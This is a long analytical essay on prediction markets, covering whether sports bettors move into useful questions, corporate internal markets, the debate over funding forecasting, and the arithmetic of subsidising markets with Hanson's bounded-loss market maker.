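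Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) had already noted in *Prediction Markets* that most markets of this kind combine risk sharing, fun and information as motives for trading. It is unclear whether enough people want the risk sharing. Whitaker and Mazlish argued, before Buterin's proposal, that finance already offers most useful hedges. Savers can buy inflation-linked government bonds, and a fixed-rate mortgage protects a homeowner better than a basket of contracts would. Their argument is weaker for tenants, since no bond tracks rents in one city. It is also weaker where the ordinary hedge is imprecise. An oil future rises when war threatens a shipping lane, but it also moves for many other reasons, and a shipper deciding whether to reroute a cargo would rather know the chance of an attack.

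People do use the exchanges for hedges they can't buy elsewhere. Morrow describes a Manhattan bar that promised free drinks if the Knicks won the first game of the basketball finals, then bet $5,000 on the Knicks. The bet netted $8,000, which nearly covered the drinks. Sports fans had made that market liquid enough for the bar to use, so in a small way the popular bets did what their defenders say.

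Buterin's scheme would still draw little forecasting effort to most of the neglected questions. Households would pay to insure against rent, food and transport costs, but official statistics and forecasts for these often exist already. Few households would know how to insure against weak AI regulation. A hotel might want to insure against a pandemic, but the seller would charge for the long wait, so the price would still poorly reflect a pandemic's probability.

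### Where sports traders go next

Kalshi data cited by CEI show that more than a third of customers who trade on sports go on to trade in other markets. A Sacred Heart University poll found that a quarter of people who use prediction markets trade in non-sports markets. Both figures count people, so someone who once bet $5 on the price of Bitcoin or on which words a politician would use counts as much as someone who studies inflation every month.

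Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) sampled accounts from the most recent trades on ten busy events, so they are mostly the kind of people the argument is about. The typical user placed about three-quarters of their trades on one topic, and 24% traded only one. The median user made 46 trades over the six weeks, and a typical trade was $6.50, so trades outside a user's main topic come to perhaps $75 per person. Pew did not report how much of that went to sport, crypto or questions a ministry might find useful.

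Any movement in other data is towards sport. Chepkova (2026), in *How Polymarket Users Move From Crypto to Sports And Why It Matters*, reports an analysis of 1.29 million accounts by Bitget Wallet, a company that sells crypto wallets. Crypto made up nearly 40% of trading among the smallest accounts, while sport's share was 22.7% among lower-volume users and 29.2% among mid-sized ones. The company concluded that people arrive for crypto and stay for sport, but this is a guess, because it compared large and small accounts in a single quarter and didn't follow the same people over time.

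### Schwarz's 6,797 useful markets

If popular questions brought traders to important ones, trading on the important ones should have grown as the exchanges did. Dan Schwarz tested this in a 2026 essay for the magazine Asterisk. He built Google's current internal prediction market, was chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with the markets he was judging.

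Schwarz began with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, with a sample of older Kalshi ones. He removed categories he considered never useful, such as sport, crypto and celebrities, which left 13,500. He then used his company's AI tools to sort these by the kind of benefit they might offer, adjusting the criteria until he was satisfied, and ended with 6,797. He describes the original 194,000 as all the markets on both exchanges, but Mancino and colleagues counted about 623,000 on Polymarket alone over almost the same period, so he must have left many out before he began.

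| Possible use | Markets | Volume | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known risks, such as wars and bank failures | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitics more than any other risk |
| Interpreting news through its effect on, say, a recession | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% on US interest rates |
| Forecasting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | 47% on a government shutdown, Judy Shelton's possible nomination to chair the Federal Reserve, and a TikTok ban |
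| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds on the Epstein files |

The remaining markets, roughly 435, were meant to produce new information. They include a few dozen on AI, with about $25 million of trading on which laboratory would have the best model on a given date. That is 0.4% of the trading in the four groups in the table. Schwarz thought these markets were not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Kalshi's weekly version relied on Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer.

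Donald Trump's decisions account for much of the rest. Schwarz did find value in the 196 markets on tariffs, which had $144 million of trading and which many businesses could use. But a trader who follows Trump's tariffs because Trump is entertaining may not stay for his successor's trade policy.

Trading in the useful markets grew quickly until late 2024, then stopped growing. It peaked at $534 million a month around the US election, with a median of $81,000 per market. By early 2026 it was $466 million a month and the median had fallen to $42,000. Over the same period, sports trading grew rapidly. The two exchanges together averaged under $4 billion a month in 2025 and reached nearly $24 billion in April 2026. One per cent of that is about half of a month's useful trading in Schwarz's data, so even a small shift from sport to useful markets ought to be visible.

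The decline in the median is weaker evidence against this view than it appears. Average trading per useful market fell from $2.3 million to about $1 million, but the total fell much less because the exchanges were opening roughly 470 useful markets a month instead of 230. Adding many small markets lowers the median even if no traders leave the existing ones. Schwarz also counts all of a market's trading in the month it opened, so the latest months look low because some markets that opened in early 2026 were still trading. Much of the peak came from two subjects, Trump's inauguration ($400 million) and Romania's annulled election ($327 million).

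Schwarz's filters also removed the best example on the other side, the company earnings questions that Zitzewitz pointed to. Schwarz considered them formulaic, although he grants that they could be useful in theory. Kalshi has since opened a section for them, according to Finance Magnates' *75% of Kalshi Users Never Trade*. DeFi Rate's *New Report* describes growth of 905% in a year in economics markets, to $112 million a month on the two exchanges, and of 1,637% in technology and science, to $123 million. Those increases start from about $11 million and $7 million, and the categories include the interest-rate and best-model contracts that Schwarz found inadequate. Serious trading has grown, but most of it is on a few questions that were already well covered.

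Schwarz cites Kalshi's COVID markets as evidence that billions in bets have not delivered useful forecasts. When the exchange opened in July 2021, it listed the weekly questions on case numbers and vaccinations that public-health experts had asked for. They averaged $8,000 each. One, on whether German cases would pass a threshold in the last week of December 2021, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did pass it. These markets aren't a test of the spillover argument, because Kalshi had no sports customers at the time. They do show that listing a good question, with clear rules and a quick result, isn't enough to attract traders.

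A comparison between the exchanges gives stronger evidence. Schwarz told Clara Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that useful questions draw about eight times as much trading on Polymarket as on Kalshi, although sport has made up a far larger share of Kalshi's business. Part of the gap must be due to US rules that make it hard for Kalshi to list contracts on wars, the largest group of useful markets. But the gap still counts against the view that serious trading comes from sports customers. So does the trading on Polymarket's separate American site, though the site was very new, having opened in May 2026. About 99% of its trading over a month was on sport, according to TickerTracker figures that Morrow cites.

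### Whether more money makes better prices

Money attracted by popular questions could make prices more accurate on the serious questions it does reach, even if it doesn't spread to new ones. Schwarz took the price of each resolved market 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement and compared it with the result. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of his sample, those with more trading were more accurate. In shorter markets he found no statistically significant relationship. He suspects that heavily traded short markets attract uninformed traders, or that a few large bettors account for much of the volume.

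The result for long markets is encouraging for slow questions, but it doesn't show that the money caused the accuracy. Famous questions attract heavy reporting as well as traders, and the reporting would help any forecaster. Schwarz compared similar markets on the same exchange to limit differences in difficulty, but such comparisons can't remove those differences entirely.

Mancino and colleagues judged Polymarket much more favorably. They ranked each of their 679 markets by dollars, trades and number of traders, averaged the three ranks into an attention score, and then checked whether the price a week before the end was within 25 points of the outcome. Markets that passed held 68.2% of the sample's trading. Another 22.1% was in 19 popular markets that failed, most of it on the 2024 presidential election. Popularity did not seem to hurt accuracy, as 11% of the high-attention markets failed,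 compared with 29% of the others. They concluded that trading on Polymarket mainly gathers information and only occasionally follows attention.

But their sample came from the 1,000 largest markets, and even its low-attention markets averaged nearly $6 million of trading, about 140 times the $42,000 in Schwarz's median useful market. The 68.2% is therefore evidence that prices are informative in markets that already attract many traders, which supporters and critics of the spillover argument both believe. Whether those traders will ever reach a question on vaccine supply remains untested by this result.

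### Fun questions at Google

Google's internal market is the closest thing to a deliberate test of this view. From April 2005 its employees traded with an artificial currency, the Gooble, and at the end of each quarter exchanged their holdings for tickets in a raffle with $10,000 of prizes. Most questions concerned the business, such as how many people would use Gmail. About a third were for fun, such as how well critics would rate a Star Wars film. Cowgill and Zitzewitz explain that the organisers added the fun questions to increase participation in the others.

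Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that trading in fun and serious markets rose and fell together by day, week and month. They suggested that the fun markets might create liquidity for the serious ones rather than crowd them out. But other things would produce the same pattern. Everyone received new Goobles at the start of each quarter, and trading was heaviest in the first month. One employee had also written a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades, many of them to exploit inconsistent prices, and a robot like that trades wherever other people place offers, whatever the subject.

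Their trade counts allow a rougher test over time. They separated out the questions on which one answer was clearly better for Google, and about four in five of the rest were fun.

| Period | Trades per question, answer mattered to Google | Trades per question, others (mostly fun) |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2005 | about 240 | about 240 |
| 2006 | about 310 | about 450 |
| January to September 2007 | about 110 | about 170 |

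Both kinds of question grew in 2006, and both lost more than 60% of their trading per question in 2007. The fun questions may have brought people in, but two years of them did not build a lasting habit of trading on the company's business. The share of all trades on questions that mattered to Google fell from 69% in 2005 to 36% in 2007, partly because the organisers were listing more fun questions. Participation still rose, and *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, `Star Wars' Success* (Harrison, 2008) put it at 2,000 people by July 2008, up from the 1,463 who had traded by September 2007.

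Koch Industries, a large maker of fuels and basic materials, got people to trade on mostly serious questions. It invited 58 employees chosen for their expertise, and 57 of them traded. Only about 4% of the questions were for fun, and there were no cash prizes, though the company publicised the names of the most successful traders. The average participant made 220 trades, compared with 48 at Google. There were so many questions that each attracted only about nine trades, yet Cowgill and Zitzewitz found the prices well calibrated from the start. The prices' squared errors were 8% to 9% smaller than those of the thresholds that Koch's own experts had picked when writing the questions. Koch paid for its employees' time, which is a kind of subsidy, but it evidently didn't need thousands of traders.

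*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists more than two dozen companies that tried such markets, among them Ford, Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard, and reports that most early adopters gave up after a trial. Google's first market ended after the people who founded it left. Google started another in 2020, and Schwarz again listed entertaining questions to attract staff. Google Cloud reports more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees. But employees who spoke to the blog Astral Codex Ten for *Mantic Monday* saw no sign that executives gave the results much attention when making decisions.

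Sometimes managers paid attention to the forecasts and disliked them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. At Google, by contrast, an executive told a company-wide meeting that traders had bet heavily against a hiring target the company had missed for six quarters. Management changed its plans and filled the post that quarter.

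### What would settle it

Polymarket's records are public, so a researcher could follow every account whose first trade was on sport for a year or two and count the dollars it later put into a fixed list of serious questions. The list would have to leave out elections, interest rates and Trump, which clearly attract traders already. Kalshi publishes no trader identifiers, so only Kalshi could do the same for its customers.

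The courts may provide a better experiment. If the Ninth Circuit's ruling forces Kalshi to withdraw sports bets from some states and not others, customers in those states will still be able to bet on economics and policy. If their trading on those subjects then falls well behind trading elsewhere, sport was supporting it.

Exchanges could also test this view with a trial. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to randomise which of Google's goals got a market, to see whether having one changed the result, but Google had too few goals for them to detect an effect of plausible size. Kalshi lists thousands of questions, and could choose at random which serious ones to display next to a big game. It could also relist its weekly disease questions under the 2021 rules, without subsidy or promotion. They drew $8,000 each when Kalshi had no sports fans. If they still draw about that much now that it has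 millions of customers, the sports fans aren't trading them.

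## The view that the shortage is of users, not of forecasts

Even if sports fans started trading Kalshi's weekly disease questions and the prices became accurate, hospitals would still have to read the prices and change what they do. Several people who know the field well doubt that many would. Some of them conclude that donors should stop paying for forecasts, and others that donors should pay to get forecasts used.

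### Abramovitch's case against more funding

Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. But in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he told effective altruists, who try to give money where it does the most good, that forecasting isn't useful.

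Abramovitch estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and investors have put billions more into Kalshi and Polymarket. He thinks spending on that scale should have visible results. Campaigners for hens can point to hundreds of millions of birds living outside cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved, but he knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision on something its sponsors care about. He accepts that donors were right to try a few long shots, since one big success can make up for many failures, but he thinks the same reasoning requires them to stop funding the ones that fail.

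He thinks the money kept coming because forecasting is fun. It lets clever people compete and be right when others are wrong, and they can feel that they are improving the world's knowledge when they move a price from 57% to 53%. He also objects that most of the money went to platforms, software and research, when it could have paid teams of forecasters or subsidised markets on important questions. He argues that if forecasts were so useful, donors would have bought them.

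That last objection weakens his conclusion, because if donors have rarely paid for answers to important questions, the lack of results is little evidence of what would happen if they did. One reader replied that he posts questions on Metaculus because he wants the answers, but too few people forecast them for him to change his mind. Abramovitch thought the reader would learn more by asking three smart people. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform that collects forecasts of research results, pointed out that asking a few smart people is also forecasting, and that people know how well it works because of research on forecasting. In her data, five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd.

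The point about fun is a guess about motives. It would explain why donors kept funding something useless, but it isn't evidence that forecasting is useless.

### Checking the $100 million

Abramovitch said he had added up totals from the spreadsheets of Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The donor's published totals are lower than his. It reported 22 forecasting grants worth more than $26 million in spring 2024 and, by 2025, 31 grants worth more than $44 million on a page called *Forecasting*. One of Abramovitch's readers put the forecasting programme's grants for 2025 alone at $15.9 million. Adding that to the $44 million would give only about $60 million, and the two figures probably overlap.

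Some of his figures for individual groups are also too high. He wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that pays experts and superforecasters to answer policy questions, had received tens of millions. Open Philanthropy's grant pages list $6.3 million for its work on the *Science of Forecasting*, $10.08 million in *General Support* from February 2025, and $1.07 million for an *AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. The last grant came from the AI programme, so it presumably isn't in the forecasting total. Three smaller awards bring the institute's total to about $17.7 million. He said that Sage, a software group, had received millions, but the grant for its *Software Tools for Forecasting* was $550,000. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, told him it had not received millions either, and he promised a correction. He was closer on Metaculus, which received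 $2.75 million for *Platform Development* in April 2024 alone.

Other donors, investments in companies such as Manifold, and a broader definition of forecasting could account for some of the gap. Another reader guessed that donors concerned with AI and the long-term future spend about $10 million a year on forecasting, and thought that even this required counting groups like METR, which tests what AI models can do. The true total is probably well above $44 million, but the published grants don't add up to $100 million. Abramovitch's argument would hold even if his figure were halved, since spending $50 million without improving a single decision would still be a poor return.

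### What a forecast is worth

A forecast is useful only if it could change a decision. Suppose a shipping company must decide whether to send a cargo through a strait during a war or take a detour that costs $1 million and avoids the risk. An attack would cost the company $10 million. It should take the detour if the chance of an attack is above 10%, because the expected loss from sailing through is then more than $1 million.

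| The company's estimate moves | Choice before | Choice after | Worth of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 60% to 63% | Detour | Detour | Nothing |
| from 5% to 20% | Sail through | Detour | $1 million |
| from 20% to 5% | Detour | Sail through | $500,000 |
| from 9% to 11% | Sail through | Detour | $100,000 |

In the second row, sailing through at a 20% risk would cost $2 million on average, so the $1 million detour saves $1 million. In the third, the company saves the $1 million cost of the detour and accepts an expected loss of $500,000. This assumes that the new estimate is correct.

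In general, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L pays when the probability of the loss is above C/L. A forecast is worth nothing unless it moves the probability across that threshold. If it does, and the new probability is p, it is worth L × |p − C/L|, so its value is at most the change in probability times L. For this company, a change from 60% to 63% could be worth at most $300,000, and only if the detour cost exactly $6 million.

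People on several sides of the argument agree that many forecasts would change few decisions. Schwarz's Asterisk essay dismisses election markets partly because hardly anyone would act differently if the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate were 45% rather than 41%. Coefficient Giving told applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that even a move from 45% to 60% in a candidate's chances has no clear policy implications for most people. A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, knows of no important institution that would respond differently to 63% and 65%. Finance is an exception, because investors can adjust their stakes in small steps.

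Jason Matheny of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, makes the opposite claim. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, he calls the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan multi-trillion-dollar decisions and says that forecasting strategies one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions. One per cent of $3 trillion is $30 billion, so his figure is about the most a one-point change could be worth. It would be worth that much only if the leaders were so close to deciding the other way that one point could change their minds, and if they followed the forecast.

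A sponsor also has to pay before knowing what the forecast will be. Suppose the shipping company starts at 5%, and good forecasting has a one-in-five chance of raising that to 20% and a four-in-five chance of lowering it to 1.25%. Only the increase would change the route, so the forecast is worth a fifth of $1 million, or $200,000. If the manager acts on such forecasts only one time in four, it is worth $50,000. A perfect forecast of whether an attack was coming would be worth $450,000 to a manager who always acted on it, but only $112,500 to this one. The company would therefore gain more from having a manager who always acts on the ordinary forecast than from giving this manager a perfect one, which is the case for spending on use before accuracy.

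Some choices do fit this form. Vivalt uses forecasts to decide how many people an experiment needs. An effect half as large takes about four times as many people to detect, so a forecast can change the budget or stop a study that is too small.

### Schwarz on who reads the forecasts

Schwarz thinks the bottleneck is getting forecasts to people who will use them. Of the five kinds of use he considers, he finds a clear audience mainly for monitoring risks. Energy traders and shipping companies can act on the odds of a ceasefire without visiting Polymarket, because Reuters, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal report its prices. But journalists quote prices on stories that are already big, since only a big story attracts enough traders. He thinks people can use markets to follow known risks, but sees no sign that markets help detect new ones.

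He is less hopeful about using forecasts to interpret news. When the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, the forecast chance of a US recession rose from about 25% to about 35%, which gave readers a rough measure of how much the closure mattered. Professional economists and interest-rate futures already provide most of this information, though more slowly. He doesn't expect people affected by policies to follow policy markets closely while bets on Trump dominate them. He does see demand for forecasts about AI, and better questions could plausibly meet it.

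Schwarz also doubts that checking leaders' claims changes any decisions, but he may be too harsh. In June 2025 many Middle East experts dismissed the idea that the United States would strike Iran's nuclear sites. Markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58% while the bombers were on their way. An airline with flights over the region could have used that estimate.

His best evidence comes from Metaculus, his former employer. It has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks over more than ten years, but he says they have had minimal effect on institutions. It has also tried conditional questions, which ask what will happen if a government adopts a given policy, and institutions didn't take those up either. Metaculus has no trading, so neither a lack of gamblers nor the cost of waiting can explain this. Kalshi's COVID markets are weaker evidence.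 No hospital system or disease agency adopted them, but a hospital that ignored a 3% forecast just before Omicron arrived lost nothing by it.

But well-calibrated forecasts can still answer the wrong questions. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* lists three steps to success: someone writes questions that bear on a decision, the forecasts are accurate enough to trust, and the people deciding are willing to use them. Its author doubts that the third step is the main obstacle among effective altruists, having seen cases where people wanted forecasts and nobody produced useful ones. If that is right, Metaculus had little effect partly because few of its questions were tied to a decision. Schwarz's own firm, FutureSearch, has tried to tie forecasts to decisions. A grant maker enters options, such as no, partial or full funding, and the program estimates how much the grant would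 change the outcome the applicant wants. FutureSearch sells this program, so its claims about the benefits need outside confirmation.

Forecasts may go unused even when they have willing readers and address relevant questions. The founder of a firm that has run forecasting projects for more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks over 20 years says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He says managers ignored accurate forecasts of late products and overspent budgets because acting on them meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. A vendor has reason to blame its customers, but his account fits the four companies that closed or limited their internal markets after bad news. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, sees a similar problem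 among experts. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), he said that famous experts gain little by giving numbers, because the best they can do against other forecasters is tie.

On this view, sending better forecasts to more people would not help much. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* similarly complains that forecasters have responded to the lack of users by making their methods more complex. The founder now puts forecasts inside longer analyses of a few possible futures, which he finds senior people will read. He admits that this only partly solves the incentive problem.

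### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and founded it with Tetlock and others, replied to Abramovitch in the comments under the post. He shares many of the concerns but says that forecasts have already informed important decisions. He writes that the institute's work has influenced leading AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, particularly against the use of AI to make biological weapons. He also says that the institute has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies, but that he can't publish most of the details.

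He gives one example that outsiders can partly check. In an earlier tournament, the institute's forecasters predicted that AI models would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and their forecasts showed that progress on those tests did not explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy later offered grants for better tests and cited the tournament in its announcement. Rosenberg says the funder told the institute that the tournament had played a part in the decision. But Open Philanthropy was also the institute's main funder, and it might have offered the grants anyway.

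Rosenberg also points to citations in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports, the New York Times and the Economist. Citations show that people read the work, but a writer can cite a probability without changing a conclusion because of it. A trial that gave forecasts to randomly chosen decision-makers and not to others would be better evidence. Vivalt knew of no such trial and was planning one.

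He thinks forecasting should be compared with think tanks and data publishers such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. Governments and donors are spending billions on AI policy, and he thinks it reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on a clearer view of what to expect. The comparison makes the standard of proof much lower. But he admits that most attempts to evaluate think tanks have disappointed him, and if nobody knows what think tanks achieve, resembling one is a weak defence. Vivalt instead suggested a rough calculation, starting from organisations interested in forecasts that together spend more than $100 billion a year. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, they would be worth $10 million a year. But she said it is hard to know what share of the spending forecasts inform or how much they change it,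 and Abramovitch distrusts any estimate that multiplies a big number by a small percentage.

Some of Rosenberg's own criticisms are more damaging than Abramovitch's. He says forecasting's effect has fallen far short of what he had long hoped for. Experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress in AI, and his institute has yet to identify whom policymakers should trust on it. Influence does good only when the forecasts are right. A company that relied on forecasts of slow progress might prepare its safeguards too late, and this would still count as a decision informed by forecasting. He also thinks that forecasts work best alongside detailed research that explains them, which often doesn't exist, and that researchers still struggle to fit conditional forecasts of policies to what decision-makers need. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said at the Harvard conference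 that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from questions that policymakers care about.

Rosenberg says his job depends on the answer, and Abramovitch told him to assume that this makes him overrate forecasting. But Rosenberg is also one of the few people who know what happened in the confidential cases, so an independent reviewer who could read the files would be more useful than further argument between the two.

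### What funders and paying clients did

Open Philanthropy had made forecasting grants since 2015. In *New Grantmaking Program*, which announced a separate forecasting programme, Tereick (2024) said that the team wanted both to persuade decision-makers to use forecasting and to provide accurate forecasts on questions that could influence them. The team did not yet know which kind of project was most promising, he said. So two years before Abramovitch's post, the largest donor was already considering how to get decision-makers to use forecasts.

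In its last big call for proposals, Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. It told applicants that evidence of demand from people who make high-stakes decisions would count in their favour. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than planned. It closed the fund on 30 March and gave no reason in either notice.

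The closure is weak evidence that Coefficient Giving agrees with Abramovitch, because it came almost four weeks before his EA Forum post of 25 April, and Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. One reader thought this an improvement, because forecasting projects will presumably now have to meet the same standards as a fund's other grants. Abramovitch also welcomed the closure, though he didn't expect Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

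EA Funds, which distributes money from many donors, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund that will support forecasting. This probably favours questions about AI over other neglected ones, because for now the new fund will pay for work on biosecurity and nuclear risk only where they involve AI. Someone who wants forecasts of natural pandemics may have fewer places to apply for funding.

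Clients who pay for forecasts are better evidence of demand than donors, because they expect to use what they buy. Commissioned work is also better evidence than exchange prices, which are free to read. The Swift Centre says that most of its income comes from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. It has worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. One of Abramovitch's readers believed that AI companies also pay Rosenberg's institute for forecasts to help plan their safety work. These clients want answers to their own questions and often keep them private, so their money does little to fund questions whose answers matter slightly to everyone.

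The Founders Pledge employee offers a different reason to fund forecasting. He investigated a grant to start a forecasting team at a think tank on international security, and almost everyone he interviewed valued choosing questions, exposing disagreements and breaking an argument into steps, and regarded good forecasts as a side effect. If they are right, the shipping example leaves out some of the benefit, because a team could learn a great deal while producing a 63% forecast that changes nothing. But the sponsor would then be paying to train analysts, and should compare the cost with that of other training.

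## What a subsidy to a prediction market buys

Clients pay for forecasts that help with their own decisions, so a question whose answer matters a little to everyone still needs a donor. The donor could offer a bet. In *How Can Donors Incentivize Good Predictions on Important but Unpopular Topics?*, a donor offers even odds and somebody bets yes. The donor can't tell whether that person thinks the chance is 60% or 99%. The donor could next offer a bet at 75%, then at 62.5% if somebody bets no, and so on, but every round puts more money at risk.

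Robin Hanson's solution was a program that changes the odds after every trade and can't lose more than an amount the sponsor sets in advance. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) called it the de facto standard for subsidised prediction markets.

### A market maker with a fixed budget

Hanson's program takes the other side of every trade, so one person can trade without waiting for another to turn up. It keeps a count of the contracts that traders hold. If they hold Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts, the program calculates

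C = b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and a buyer pays whatever amount the purchase adds to C. The price of one more "yes" contract is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. A question with more than two possible answers has one term in the sum for each. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Before anyone trades, "yes" costs 50 cents and C equals b ln 2, which is also the most the sponsor can lose on a yes/no question. If traders keep buying "yes", their total payments approach Y − b ln 2, and the program owes them Y if they are right. A sponsor willing to lose $1,000 therefore sets b at 1,000/0.693, or about 1,443.

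Suppose a trader believes the chance is 60%.

- She buys 585 "yes" contracts, which moves the price from 50 to 60 cents. C rises from $1,000 to $1,322, so she pays $322, or 55 cents each on average.
- If the event happens, she receives $585, a profit of $263.
- If it doesn't, she loses the $322.
- At a 60% chance, her expected gain is 0.6 × 263 − 0.4 × 322, or about $29.

She stops at 60 cents because the next contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows more generally that a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p) if that outcome occurs. This is a proper scoring rule, so a trader who considers only the current trade and doesn't mind risk does best by moving the price to her own probability estimate.

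If a second trader then moves the price from 60% to 80% and the event happens, he makes $415, which brings the sponsor's total cost to $678. The sponsor would have paid the same if one person had moved the price straight from 50% to 80%. The cost depends only on where the price starts and ends, so traders who push it back and forth pay one another. If the event doesn't happen, the first trader loses $322 and the second loses $1,000, both to the sponsor.

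The sponsor's expected cost can be far below the maximum. If the true chance is 60% and the price ends there, the sponsor expects to lose $29, which is what the trader expects to gain. If both are 90%, the expected loss is $531. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) describes this loss as the cost of gathering information. The no-trade theorem no longer applies, because the subsidy lets traders as a group expect to profit.

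The same method can produce conditional forecasts, which a sponsor choosing between policies may want most. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) reports Hanson's observation that one market covering every combination of several yes/no questions needs no more subsidy than separate markets on each. With b at 1,443, a market on whether a law passes and whether an accident follows has four outcomes and costs at most $2,000, the same as two separate markets. Its prices also give the chance of an accident if the law passes, which prices in separate markets don't. However, exact prices quickly become impractical to calculate as the number of questions grows.

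### Choosing how far a trade moves the price

Setting b is something of a "black art", a phrase Brahma and his co-authors quote. With $1,000 of subsidy at risk, an order for 100 contracts moves the price from 50% to 51.7%. With $100 at risk, the same order costs the trader $58 and moves the price to 66.7%, so a reader can't tell whether the price reflects research or one person's hunch.

Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a simpler rule. The sponsor offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 53, and after each trade moves both prices in proportion to how much of the offer the trader took. With 1,000 contracts on each side, the most the sponsor could lose is about $2,500. Hanson's program with the same maximum loss would be easier to move near 50%, where about 720 contracts shift the price by five points, and harder to move between 90% and 95%, where the same shift would take about 2,700. This fits a theorem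 in Chen and Pennock's paper that, for a given maximum loss, no market maker of this kind can be harder to move than another at every price.

Brahma and his co-authors built a market-making program that learns from each trade and narrows the gap between its buying and selling prices as it becomes more confident. They compared it with Hanson's program by having the same people trade in two markets at once, one run by each program, on the horizontal and vertical movements of a point wandering across a screen. The learning program gave steadier prices and lost less on average, but it has no maximum loss. Mowshowitz advises starting with an obviously naive market maker that follows published rules, because traders come to a thin market when they can see who is going to lose, and moving to a smarter one as the market matures.

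### Research and waiting

If the question takes five years to settle and savings earn 4% a year, the trader's $322 would earn about $70 in the bank, more than twice her expected gain. The sponsor can't fix this by spending more, because the stake and the gain both grow in proportion to b.

| Most the sponsor can lose | Stake needed to move 50% to 60% | Expected gain | Interest given up over five years |
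|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $322 | $29 | $70 |
| $10,000 | $3,219 | $290 | $697 |
| $100,000 | $32,193 | $2,905 | $6,975 |

She wouldn't buy even one contract, because a 60% chance of $1 in five years is worth 49.3 cents today and the first contract costs 50 cents, however much the sponsor has put up. Her 9% return beats savings only if the question settles within about two years and two months.

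The larger subsidy does pay for research. Suppose a question settles next month, and $200 of work would show whether the true chance is 60% or 40%. With $1,000 at risk, the work would bring in $29 either way, so it isn't worth doing. With $10,000 at risk, it would bring in $290.

Slow questions can still attract traders if the opening price is badly wrong. Someone who believes the probability is 90% would buy until the price reached 74%, even with a five-year wait. But a sponsor who deliberately sets a bad opening price mostly pays the first trader for common knowledge. In *Subsidize Real Money Prediction Markets on High Impact Topics*, a critic of Ezra Brodey's grant proposal suspected that the first trader would take a huge share of the money. Brodey agreed that a market maker was not the ideal form of subsidy and planned to open his markets as close to the right price as he could.

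### Rare catastrophes

Opening at a sensible price creates a different problem for rare events. The health ministry from earlier puts the chance of a pandemic at 4% and could learn that it is really 7% or 1%. If it opens a market at 4% and wants a researcher to have an expected gain of $20,000, it must set b at about 1.5 million. It must then set aside $4.9 million in case there is a pandemic and the price has risen to 100%.

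The ministry would almost certainly get most of this back, and it could afford $4.9 million in a pandemic that cost $2 billion. Attracting traders is harder. Someone who learns that the chance is 1% must stake $2.1 million on "no" to move the price to 1%, for an expected gain of about $25,000. That is a return of 1.2%, less than four months' interest at 4%.

So the market maker suits questions with a fairly even chance and a result within a year or two. On a five-year question with a true chance of 2%, the price would stop falling at 19.5% even if the market opened at 50%, because 19.5% is the upper end of the range in which the wait alone keeps traders from correcting the price.

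### Traders who dislike risk

The arithmetic so far assumes that the trader cares only about her average gain. Suppose instead that she has $1,000 in all, and that losing half of it would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her. She still thinks the probability is 60%, the question settles soon, and the price opens at 50%.

| Most the sponsor can lose | Price at which she stops | Her stake | Her expected gain |
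|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 58.8% | $28 | $3 |
| $1,000 | 54.1% | $124 | $19 |
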